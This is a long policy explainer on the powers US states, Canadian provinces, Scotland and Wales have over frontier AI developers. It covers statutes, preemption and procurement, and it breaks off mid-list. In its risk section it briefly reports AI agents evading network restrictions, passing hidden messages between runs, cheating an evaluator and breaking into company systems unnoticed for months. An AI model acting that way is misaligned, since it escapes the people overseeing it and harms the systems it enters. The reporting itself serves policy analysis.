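# What subnational governments without regulatory power can do about frontier AI risk

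## What is frontier AI risk, and where could a government step in?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and most of the world's governments have no direct say in how they do it. Subnational governments, such as US states, Canadian provinces, Scotland and Wales, often have even less power over these companies. A national law may bar them from regulating AI companies, the constitution may reserve the subject for the national legislature, or they may have a power to regulate that is legally uncertain or that they haven't used. They still buy AI, run public services with it, issue permits for data centres, sell electricity, pay for university research and lobby ministers. Whether any of this can make a disaster less likely depends on the stage of a model's development or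 use at which the danger arises, and on who influences decisions at that stage.

### Drawing a line around the frontier

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that takes a great deal of data and computing to produce, and that other firms can use to build many products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models.

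That works as a description but not as a legal test, because a company has to know whether a law applies to it before anyone has measured what its model can do. California's legislators used the amount of computation instead. Their Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one with 26 zeros after it). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is any company that has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds in laws that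 take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A firm that only resells a frontier model, or builds a chatbot on top of one, is not a frontier developer.

Governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, or even released, so they use the size of the training run as a proxy for its capabilities. This is the usual reason for focusing on computing power, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield adds that the scheme loses much of its appeal if better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power.

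By December 2026 that had started to happen. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the disclosure, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter on the post thinks the largest Claude models still exceed the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objection that a lower cutoff of 10^25 would burden smaller developers. The present threshold probably catches the biggest models and misses some very capable ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the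 definitions every year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027.

### What could go wrong

Severe risk is the risk of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control over AI systems. SB 53 defines a narrower "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois and New York definitions are virtually identical.

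Making a dangerous pathogen takes skills that few people have, and most of them don't want to hurt anyone. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory work at an expert's level could make those skills available to someone who does. SB 53 doesn't count information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, so only the help a model adds is relevant.

Cyberattacks raise the same worry, but the model can also carry out the attack itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed in 2025 had been documented a year later. Models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

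Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The clearest case so far comes from OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got around network restrictions during the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests. They passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. That should worry anyone who hopes to rely on company monitoring. Nobody died, and OpenAI stopped the activity.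 A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly concluded that this success offers no assurance about more capable systems, which seems right.

AI that speeds up AI research also poses a risk, though an indirect one. It leaves less time to find and fix the other problems, and if AI came to do all of the research, people might lose track of what they were building. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says developers must avoid such "recursive self-improvement" without human oversight.

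METR, an independent evaluation group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) shows how uncertain the speedup estimate is. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. It also comes mostly from tasks with clear right answers. Even the low end is an acceleration, though, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's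 July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

California's definition does not list faster research itself. The law covers it only if it leads to one of the listed incidents, and Ziosi counts it among the problems the state has yet to address.

### A model's life, from training to customers

Training comes in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns patterns from enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, in Kaplan's account, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. The developer's managers decide when to start, how much computing to use, which data to train on and what to test along the way. Belfield proposed that companies notify the government before a frontier training run and perhaps, in time, wait for approval, but SB 53 requires neither.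 A government elsewhere is involved in training only if the data centre is on its land, and then its officials deal with the building, its water supply and its very large grid connection. They would not learn from an ordinary building permit which model is inside, or whether the machines are training a model at all.

Next the developer uses the model itself, often before the public knows that it exists. Staff write code with it, and agents run experiments. This stage already carries risk. The OpenAI agents broke out during internal work, and the acceleration that METR measured is also internal. The developer alone decides how much freedom the model gets. California receives limited information about this stage. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets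 another reasonable schedule. Those summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass reports of serious incidents to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include governments such as a Canadian province or the Welsh Government.

Everyone else depends on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It offers useful, voluntarily disclosed figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how computing power is used.

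A distant government first learns roughly what California's residents learn when a model is released to the public. The developer chooses the release date and doesn't need a state official's approval. California's SB 53 requires the developer to post a report on its website by that date. A large developer's report must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. An official in Edinburgh can read the report as easily as one in Sacramento, but may be able to do little about it, particularly if the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for download, since nobody can recall the copies.

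Once a model is in use, the developer and its customers each make some of the decisions. The developer sets the terms of use and can close an account. A customer decides which tasks to hand over, which records the model may see and whether an agent may act before a person has checked. Provincial health services and state benefits offices are customers, so governments with no frontier developer in their territory have by far the most contact with frontier AI at this stage. By then, however, the developer has already made most of the decisions that affect severe risk. Declining to buy a model also does not protect a hospital from an attacker who uses that model against it.

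### Hosts and everyone else

California could be called a host government because leading frontier developers have their headquarters, managers and researchers there. Most subnational governments only buy AI, have data centres on their territory, or both.

A government can have legal reach over a developer it doesn't host. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the California, New York and Illinois laws, as worded, apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which covers practically every major developer in the world. Hosting also has practical advantages. The records and the people who know what happened are close by, an employee who wants to report a danger can turn to local authorities, and the company cannot easily leave, whereas it could drop a small, distant market at little cost.

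The UK government has a fair claim to be a host, but Canada does not appear to be one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, as a UK organisation. Its headquarters are in London, though its parent company is Californian. Scotland and Wales are not hosts. When Bommasani and colleagues gave examples of frontier models in March 2025, they named the products of eight companies, all American or Chinese. The nearest Canadian candidate is Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own language models for businesses but does not rank with the frontier developers. A province that attracts a giant data centre does not become a host in this sense, because everyone who decides what to run there may be in San Francisco.

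### Severe harm and the harms that public bodies already deal with

Most public-sector AI policy addresses problems other than frontier risk. According to Bommasani and colleagues, many US states have put conditions since 2018 on automated systems that make decisions with legal effects for people. The typical fear is that software wrongly denies someone a benefit, marks down job applicants of one race, or exposes medical records. Another complaint is that households end up paying for data centres' power lines.

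These harms happen to identifiable people now, and a government that ignored them to focus on pandemics would be failing at its job. Severe harms may never happen, but they could hurt huge numbers of people at once, including people who never used the product or lived under the government that bought it. The remedies also differ. An audit of a hiring tool can show whether it treats women fairly, but not whether the underlying model can help someone culture a virus. A developer's safety framework, the document that explains how it assesses and limits severe risks, won't lower anyone's electricity bill. Some measures help with both kinds of harm. Good security protects patient records and makes a model harder to steal, provided it covers both the hospital's systems and the developer's.

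If a government adopts a measure that addresses everyday AI risks and describes it simply as "AI safety", voters and ministers may wrongly believe that someone has dealt with the severe risks too.

### Three questions for any tool

A government's contracts and planning conditions may bind someone other than the frontier developer. A clause in a contract with a reseller binds the reseller, and it changes the developer's behaviour only if the reseller has to obtain something from the developer to comply, or if the developer wants the business enough to offer it. A planning condition binds the data centre's owner, which may be a landlord rather than the developer.

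*Does it include anything that bears on severe harm?* Tests for dangerous biological and cyber abilities would count, as would protection of model weights against theft, limits on what AI agents may do inside the company, and prompt reports when something goes wrong. A rule that data must stay in the province would not count, even if it protects privacy.

*Can anyone check compliance?* This may be the hardest question. A government can ask a supplier for an attestation, a signed statement that it has certain safeguards, but someone has to be able to verify it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, even though METR had far better access than any purchasing office is likely to get. Anthropic's reason, that the material could help other developers go faster,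 is respectable, but the redactions leave outside readers taking METR's word for a good deal. SB 53 likewise lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, although they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

Good answers to all three questions would still not amount to control, which Rosenbacke and colleagues define as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time to make a difference. They write that at most frontier companies, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

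## What powers do US states, Canadian provinces, Scotland and Wales have over AI?

The devolution statutes largely deny Scotland and Wales the power to regulate AI companies. Every US state has that power today but could lose it to a national law. The Canadian provinces have it too, though nobody has tested its limits. California used its power to pass SB 53, but most US states have never used theirs, so in practice their situation overlaps with that of Scotland and Wales. However, California's law stays in force if Congress passes no AI law, while the Scottish Parliament cannot legislate on subjects reserved to Westminster even if the UK Parliament passes none.

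### US states: free to act until Congress says otherwise

US states don't need permission from Congress to regulate AI. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states, including a general authority over health and safety that covers AI. Under the supremacy clause, however, federal law can preempt state law, either because a valid federal statute conflicts with it or because Congress expressly bars states from regulating the subject. A moratorium differs from preemption because it only pauses state authority for a time and need not put a federal standard in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025).

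Three states have used their authority on frontier developers, none of them by requiring approval in advance.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

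New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois law, SB 315, adds outside audits by firms that have no financial ties to the developer through an interest held by either side. The first audits are due in 2028. Perez reports in the trade publication MeriTalk that the bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Governor JB Pritzker justified it by saying that the federal government was "unwilling to step in".

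A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. The laws probably have more effect by getting developers to write down their commitments, which employees, journalists and prosecutors can then compare with what the company does. Illinois goes furthest on who checks whether developers keep those commitments.

### The executive order and its exceptions

A president can direct federal officials but cannot repeal a state law. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, therefore works through lawsuits, funding and agency proceedings. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of the order, required the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that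 may force AI companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. Opponents could raise that objection against any transparency law, including SB 53.

States on the list were to lose part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. Federal agencies also had to consider whether they could withhold other discretionary grants from states that passed or enforced such laws. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider whether to adopt a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules.

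Section 8(b) contains the exceptions. The order also told two presidential advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, and section 8(b) lists the kinds of state law that their draft must leave alone:

- child safety protections
- AI computing and data centre infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms
- state government procurement and use of AI
- other topics, which the order leaves open

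This list limits only what the advisers may propose. The task force may still sue over a state purchasing rule, the Commerce Department may still call one onerous, and Congress can ignore the list. But the list shows that even an administration hostile to state AI laws saw a state's own purchasing as a separate matter.

The order's argument that some state laws intrude on interstate commerce by regulating beyond the state's borders looks weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Effects in other states are not enough to invalidate a law. A law that favoured a state's own AI companies over outsiders would be much more likely to be struck down.

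Nearly a year later, the order had put pressure on states, but no court had ruled that they lack the power to regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems, which the order had singled out. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law in May 2026 with a weaker one based on giving people notice. Colorado's legislators had already delayed the original law in 2025, so the lawsuits were at most part of the reason for the change.

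In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft policy statement under which federal consumer law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. In any case, the order had asked the commission to address state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, and a duty to publish a safety framework does not require any change to outputs.

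The White House followed the order with a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, a set of recommendations to Congress with no legal force. Under the framework, states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States also should not punish developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would not preempt state law entirely and would keep generally applicable child protection laws.

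A model trained in one state can cause harm in all fifty, and nobody gains from fifty incompatible incident reporting forms. These are serious reasons to pass a good federal law, but they don't justify asking states to stop regulating development before one exists.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a text that covered subjects from AI literacy to international standards but centred on rules for frontier models. The draft would have restricted state laws for three years. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could preempt three state laws on frontier developers. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year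 preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The two sponsors then took out the frontier provisions and introduced them separately on July 23 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The new bill is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act.

Parts of the federal proposal go well beyond any state law. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and submit to annual audits. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No state has a comparable power. A provisional order would last up to 45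 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued.

In return the states would give up ground. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the bargain in section 9. Under section 9(b), no state or local government may adopt or enforce a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer handles catastrophic risks, including its test results
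- audits, certification or verification by outsiders of that work
- reports to governments about safety and security incidents

The word "new" could be read to spare duties that already existed when the bill became law, such as those in SB 53. The sponsors evidently did not intend to spare them, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets. But the summary is not law, and a state defending its statute would certainly rely on the ambiguity.

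A more serious problem is that section 9 bars state rules about catastrophic risk from any "AI model", while the bill's own duties apply only above the same computing threshold as SB 53's. A highly capable model trained with less computing could therefore escape the federal duties while states were forbidden to impose their own. Anthropic's disclosure about how little computing most of its 2026 models took makes this a realistic possibility. The bill lets the official in charge raise the threshold, which would widen the gap, but gives no power to lower it.

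#### What the savings clauses keep

Section 9(c) contains four savings clauses. States would keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules for those who use or deploy AI, laws that protect minors, and requirements "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments".

The second and fourth of these have different limits. A state may regulate users and deployers only if it imposes no substantive obligation on developers over how they build, train, evaluate or release models. The procurement clause has no such condition. Since section 9(b) applies "except as provided" in the savings clause, a state could apparently refuse to buy a model unless the developer published a safety framework, hired an auditor or reported incidents to the state, even though it could not require these by regulation.

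That is the most natural reading, but it leaves three difficulties:

1. The clause refers to procurement "by State governments". Section 9(b) binds cities and counties too, and neither the definitions section nor section 9 explains whether a city, a school district or a public university counts as a state government. A state purchasing rule might be safe while a city's identical rule was not.
2. A court would have to decide when a requirement stops "governing" procurement and starts to govern the supplier's whole business. A related line runs through the market participant doctrine, under which a state acting as an ordinary buyer escapes some of the limits on regulators.
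3. Permits and grants have no savings clause. A permit that limits a data centre's noise or water use falls outside the three barred areas, so the bill would not touch it. A permit that required the tenant to publish its tests for dangerous capabilities would probably be an "other requirement" in one of those areas, and so would fail. A grant is harder to place, because a university or company agrees to the terms in exchange for money, and one can argue that a condition nobody has to accept imposes nothing.

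The bill would also help states that host no frontier developer. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive reports on developers and help enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Montana would then get information that it now sees only if the developer chooses to publish it. A state official who cares more about severe risk than about who regulates it could reasonably prefer this bargain to the current position, if Congress fixed the threshold.

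#### Floor preemption and the bill's prospects

On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill. The main change for the states is floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. The Center for American Progress offers the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a national baseline that states may exceed.

Air pollution limits are easier to compare, however, since a limit of 10 micrograms is plainly stricter than one of 15. It is much less clear which of two AI laws is "more protective" if one demands incident reports sooner and the other demands better audits. Someone has to make the comparison, law by law or clause by clause, and Broadband Breakfast lists this among the open questions. The answer depends on the full text, which Trahan had not yet released when she announced the measure, according to the Targeted News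 Service. It is also unknown whether the procurement clause will survive in its July form, although a floor would make it less important, since a state that could regulate more strictly would have less need to do so through its contracts.

The July bill has not advanced so far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. That majority may prefer a federal minimum standard that states can exceed, but President Trump could veto it, as the libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026)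 points out. For now, the three state laws stand, and every other state can still copy them.

### Canadian provinces: a broad power nobody has tried on frontier developers

Section 91 of Canada's Constitution Act 1867 lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament may legislate, and section 92 lists those on which the provinces may. Neither list mentions AI. When someone challenges a law, a court first identifies its "pith and substance", meaning its main purpose and effect, and then decides which list that belongs to. AI is too broad to be a single subject. For example, a law against discriminatory hiring software and a law against stealing model weights could easily fall under different headings.

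Canadian provinces have a stronger claim than the federal government to regulate most aspects of AI. Section 92(13) of the Constitution Act, 1867 gives them power over "property and civil rights in the province", which covers contracts, most consumer protection, liability for injuries and the ordinary regulation of business. They also run hospitals, schools and universities. Quebec already requires businesses to tell people when a decision about them is based entirely on automated processing. Ontario passed a law in 2024 that allows it to set rules for public bodies that use AI. These laws apply to organisations that use AI and were not meant to control how developers train frontier models.

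Ottawa could defend a law on frontier developers under at least three headings:

- *Peace, order and good government.* Under this residual power Parliament may deal with matters of truly national concern. In 2021 the Supreme Court accepted minimum national standards for carbon pricing on this ground. It looked for a distinct and indivisible matter that provinces could not handle alone, because one province's refusal would do grave harm to others, and it weighed the cost to provincial autonomy. A model that helps someone make a pathogen fits this reasoning quite well, since the pathogen wouldn't stop at the Manitoba border.
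- *Trade and commerce.* Section 91(2) lets Parliament regulate trade across provincial and national borders, and also general trade affecting the whole country. The securities cases show the limit. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a federal takeover of everyday securities regulation, but in 2018 it approved a scheme aimed at systemic risk to the financial system. By analogy, a federal law on severe risks from a few developers should be safer than a general code for every business that uses AI.
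- *Criminal law.* Parliament may prohibit conduct and attach a penalty if it has a proper criminal law purpose, such as protecting health or security. In 2020 this was enough to save a federal ban on compulsory genetic testing, though only by five judges to four. It suits clear prohibitions better than a long regulatory scheme with licences and audits.

Canadian courts often accept that both levels of government may legislate on different aspects of one activity, so a valid federal law would not displace provincial power the way a US federal law can displace state power. If a company cannot obey both laws, or if the provincial law frustrates the federal law's purpose, the federal law prevails to the extent of the conflict. Parliament cannot exclude provinces from a subject that section 92 gives them simply by declaring that they must stay out.

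The main difficulty for a province is that its laws must concern matters "in the province", while frontier AI companies' managers, model weights and training runs are nearly all in the United States. Canadian courts have been fairly willing to let provincial laws apply to companies that acted elsewhere. In 2005 the Supreme Court upheld a British Columbia law that let the province sue tobacco manufacturers for the cost of treating smokers, even though much of the companies' conduct had taken place outside the province, because the law was about recovering health costs in British Columbia. In December 2024 a British Columbia court upheld the privacy commissioner's order against Clearview AI, an American company that had collected images of faces from the internet, including those of people in the province.

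These cases suggest that a province could hold a developer based elsewhere liable for harm to the province's residents, and could perhaps require any company that sells there to publish a safety framework. A duty to report on experiments inside a San Francisco office would have a weaker connection to the province. Even a valid law could be hard to enforce against companies that may have few assets in the province, though they would lose more revenue by leaving Quebec or Ontario than by leaving Prince Edward Island.

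#### The federal bill that failed

Canada's federal government tried to regulate AI through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which it introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. The Act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems and created offences for conduct likely to cause serich harm. Its stated purposes referred to interprovincial and international trade, and its prohibitions resembled criminal law, so the drafters had evidently considered which constitutional powers could support it. Critics complained that it left nearly everything important to later regulations. In 2023 the minister proposed amendments that would have added duties relating to general-purpose models. The bill died when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued on January 6, 2025, while a House of Commons committee was still studying it.

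Mark Carney's government took office later that year and appointed Evan Solomon Canada's first AI minister. Solomon said he would not revive the old bill in full. He favoured lighter regulation, new privacy legislation and faster adoption of AI. In September 2025 he set up a task force to advise on a new national AI strategy. By the end of that year the government had proposed no replacement for the bill's duties on developers.

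Canadian provinces had no federal frontier AI law to conflict with, but they still didn't legislate. The constitution probably isn't the reason. A province that wanted a modest transparency law would have a respectable constitutional case for it, and the worst likely outcome is that a court would strike down part of the law.

### Scotland and Wales: what Westminster keeps for itself

The Scotland Act 1998 lets the Scottish Parliament make laws on anything except the matters that Schedule 5 reserves to the UK Parliament. The Government of Wales Act 2006 has used the same method for Wales since April 2018, with its list in Schedule 7A. Before then, the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament) could legislate only on subjects the Act specifically gave it.

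AI is on neither list. At first sight this means that both parliaments can regulate it, and it does mean that they can regulate some uses. But several of the listed subjects catch much of what a law on frontier developers would contain:

- *Product standards, safety and liability.* A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before sale looks like a product safety rule. There is room to argue about whether a model that people reach over the internet is a "product" at all. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 uses the word for goods and electricity, which suits a kettle better than a chatbot.
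- *Telecommunications and internet services.* If a model is not a product, a developer that offers it online may well be providing an internet service, so an escape from the first reservation could lead straight into this one.
- *Data protection.* Rules on the personal data that a developer may use for training would normally fall here.
- *National security.* This would catch a law whose main aim was to keep model weights from hostile states or to stop terrorists from getting help with weapons.

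Consumer protection and intellectual property are mostly reserved as well. The more clearly a bill addresses severe risk, the more likely it is to relate to a reserved matter. A bill with the content of SB 53 would probably be outside the Scottish Parliament's powers, though no court has ruled on this.

#### How courts decide what a law "relates to"

A provision is invalid if it "relates to" a reserved matter. Under both Acts, judges decide this by looking at the provision's purpose, taking into account, among other things, its effect in all the circumstances. The Supreme Court has held that a loose or consequential connection is not enough, so the devolved legislatures have more room to act than the list of reserved matters alone suggests.

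*Imperial Tobacco v Lord Advocate* (2012) is the most helpful case for a devolved government. The Scottish Parliament had banned cigarette vending machines and open displays of tobacco in shops. A tobacco company argued that these were rules about consumer protection and product safety. The Supreme Court held that their purpose was to improve public health, which is devolved, by discouraging smoking. It did not matter that the law did this by regulating how shops sold a product.

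The court took a similar approach to data in *Christian Institute v Lord Advocate* (2016), which concerned a scheme to give every Scottish child a "named person" with access to information about the child. The scheme involved extensive data sharing, but the court held that it didn't relate to data protection, a reserved matter, because its purpose was children's wellbeing. The court still ruled against the scheme because its information-sharing rules breached the right to private life.

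Suppose the Scottish Parliament required health boards to use only AI models whose developers had published certain safety tests. The bill would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge, because its purpose would be safe care in the health service and its effect on developers would follow from that. If the bill required the same tests of every model on sale in Scotland, the health purpose would look like a pretext. Adding the word "health" to the title would do little to help, since the courts look at what a provision does as well as how its sponsors describe it.

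Neither the Scottish nor the Welsh parliament can make law for anywhere outside its own territory. The United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020 generally allows goods that can lawfully be sold in one part of the UK to be sold in the others, which weakens any stricter Scottish or Welsh product rule. The UK government can also block a Scottish bill that is within devolved powers if the bill would change the law on reserved matters and harm how that law works. It first did so in 2023, over a bill on gender recognition.

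Wales has less power than Scotland to legislate on AI. Policing and most of the justice system remain with Westminster, and the Senedd can change the private law of England and Wales, such as contract and tort, only for a purpose that is not reserved to Westminster. A Welsh liability law for AI developers would have to meet that condition. A Scottish one would not, though it might still fail if it counted as a rule on product liability, which is also reserved.

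#### What Westminster has done with the power

The UK does little to regulate frontier AI developers. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, to seek appropriate legislation for companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Existing regulators apply existing law within their own sectors. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation, but it has no statutory power to demand access.

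The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on fully automated decisions about people, and its Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers update safety rules for physical products, including the software in them. Neither act requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework. Scottish and Welsh ministers can urge the UK government to legislate, and in the meantime they can still use their devolved powers over services, money and land.

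### What each government may do

All these governments can sign contracts, decide on land use and give out money, whatever their lawmaking powers. Trade agreements, subsidy rules and ordinary principles of fair decision-making limit how they do so. The table shows the position under the law described above.

| Government | Statute | Contract | Permit | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state | May regulate frontier developers until Congress preempts it. The July FRONTIER Act would bar new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. | May set conditions for its own purchases. The July bill would expressly preserve this for "State governments", with cities in doubt. | May control land use, water and local environmental effects. The July bill would probably bar permit terms on frontier transparency. | May attach terms to its own money. The July bill has no savings clause for grants.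 |
| Canadian province | May regulate business, privacy and liability in the province. Its reach over training elsewhere is uncertain, and federal law prevails in a conflict. | May set conditions for provincial bodies, within trade agreements. | May control land use, local environmental effects and most electricity matters. | May fund universities, research and companies on terms. |
| Scotland | May regulate devolved services that use AI. Probably may not regulate frontier developers directly. | May set conditions under Scotland's own procurement rules. | May decide planning and environmental permits. Electricity regulation is mostly reserved. | May fund universities, research and companies on terms, within UK subsidy law. |
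| Wales | As Scotland, but with less power over justice and private law. | May set conditions under the UK Procurement Act 2023 and Welsh regulations. | May decide planning and environmental permits. Electricity regulation is mostly reserved. | May fund universities, research and companies on terms, within UK subsidy law. |

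## What can a government ask of AI companies when it buys from them?

A government can make its purchase of an AI system conditional on the supplier making commitments that no law requires. In practice, public buyers ask AI companies about privacy, bias and computer security, but almost never about severe risk. Even California, which passed the first US law on severe risk from frontier models, left the subject out of the purchasing order Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2026.

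### From specification to renewal

A purchase usually starts with a problem inside an agency, such as a backlog of benefit claims. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes the usual American sequence. Officials define the problem, write a request for proposals that sets out the scope and terms, compare bids on cost and technical merit, negotiate the contract and then monitor the supplier's performance. They can skip competitive bidding in an emergency or when only one supplier can meet the need, and they can order from a contract that another government has negotiated. Canadian and British buyers follow broadly the same steps.

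A government can first set a safety condition in the specification. It can announce that it will consider only models whose developers have published a safety framework, so suppliers who can't offer such a model don't bid. At the bid stage, officials can question suppliers about safety, then either exclude those with poor answers or award points. Awarding points is weaker because if price counts for 40 points out of 100 and safety for five, a bidder with a low price can ignore safety and still win. Officials have their last good chance to demand documents just before the award, because the supplier still wants the contract.

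Ongoing duties, such as reporting incidents or submitting to audits, belong in the contract. A promise made only in a supplier's bid may not bind the supplier unless the contract repeats or refers to it. Kim and Kesari warn that there is little chance to negotiate after the contract is signed, because reopening the main terms is expensive and legally complicated.

A government's conditions need to apply again whenever the supplier changes the model, or at least at renewal. This matters more for AI than for most purchases because models change quickly. In a dataset that Kim and Kesari used, state AI contracts ran for seven years on average. A seven-year contract signed in late 2019 would have begun when OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for a page. Anything the supplier certified in its bid would have described a model it replaced long before the contract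 ended. Kim and Kesari propose shorter contracts, a rule of "no test, no renewal", and a fact sheet that suppliers update whenever they retrain a model or its use changes.

### California's order of March 2026

The preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* describes public purchasing as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". The operative text is much more cautious. It gave two departments, General Services and Technology, 120 days to recommend new certifications that "may be incorporated into state contracting processes". In these certifications, companies that want state business would attest to and explain their policies and safeguards for protecting public safety and preventing misuse of their technology. The order names three subjects:

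- the exploitation or distribution of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
- models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce the risk of it
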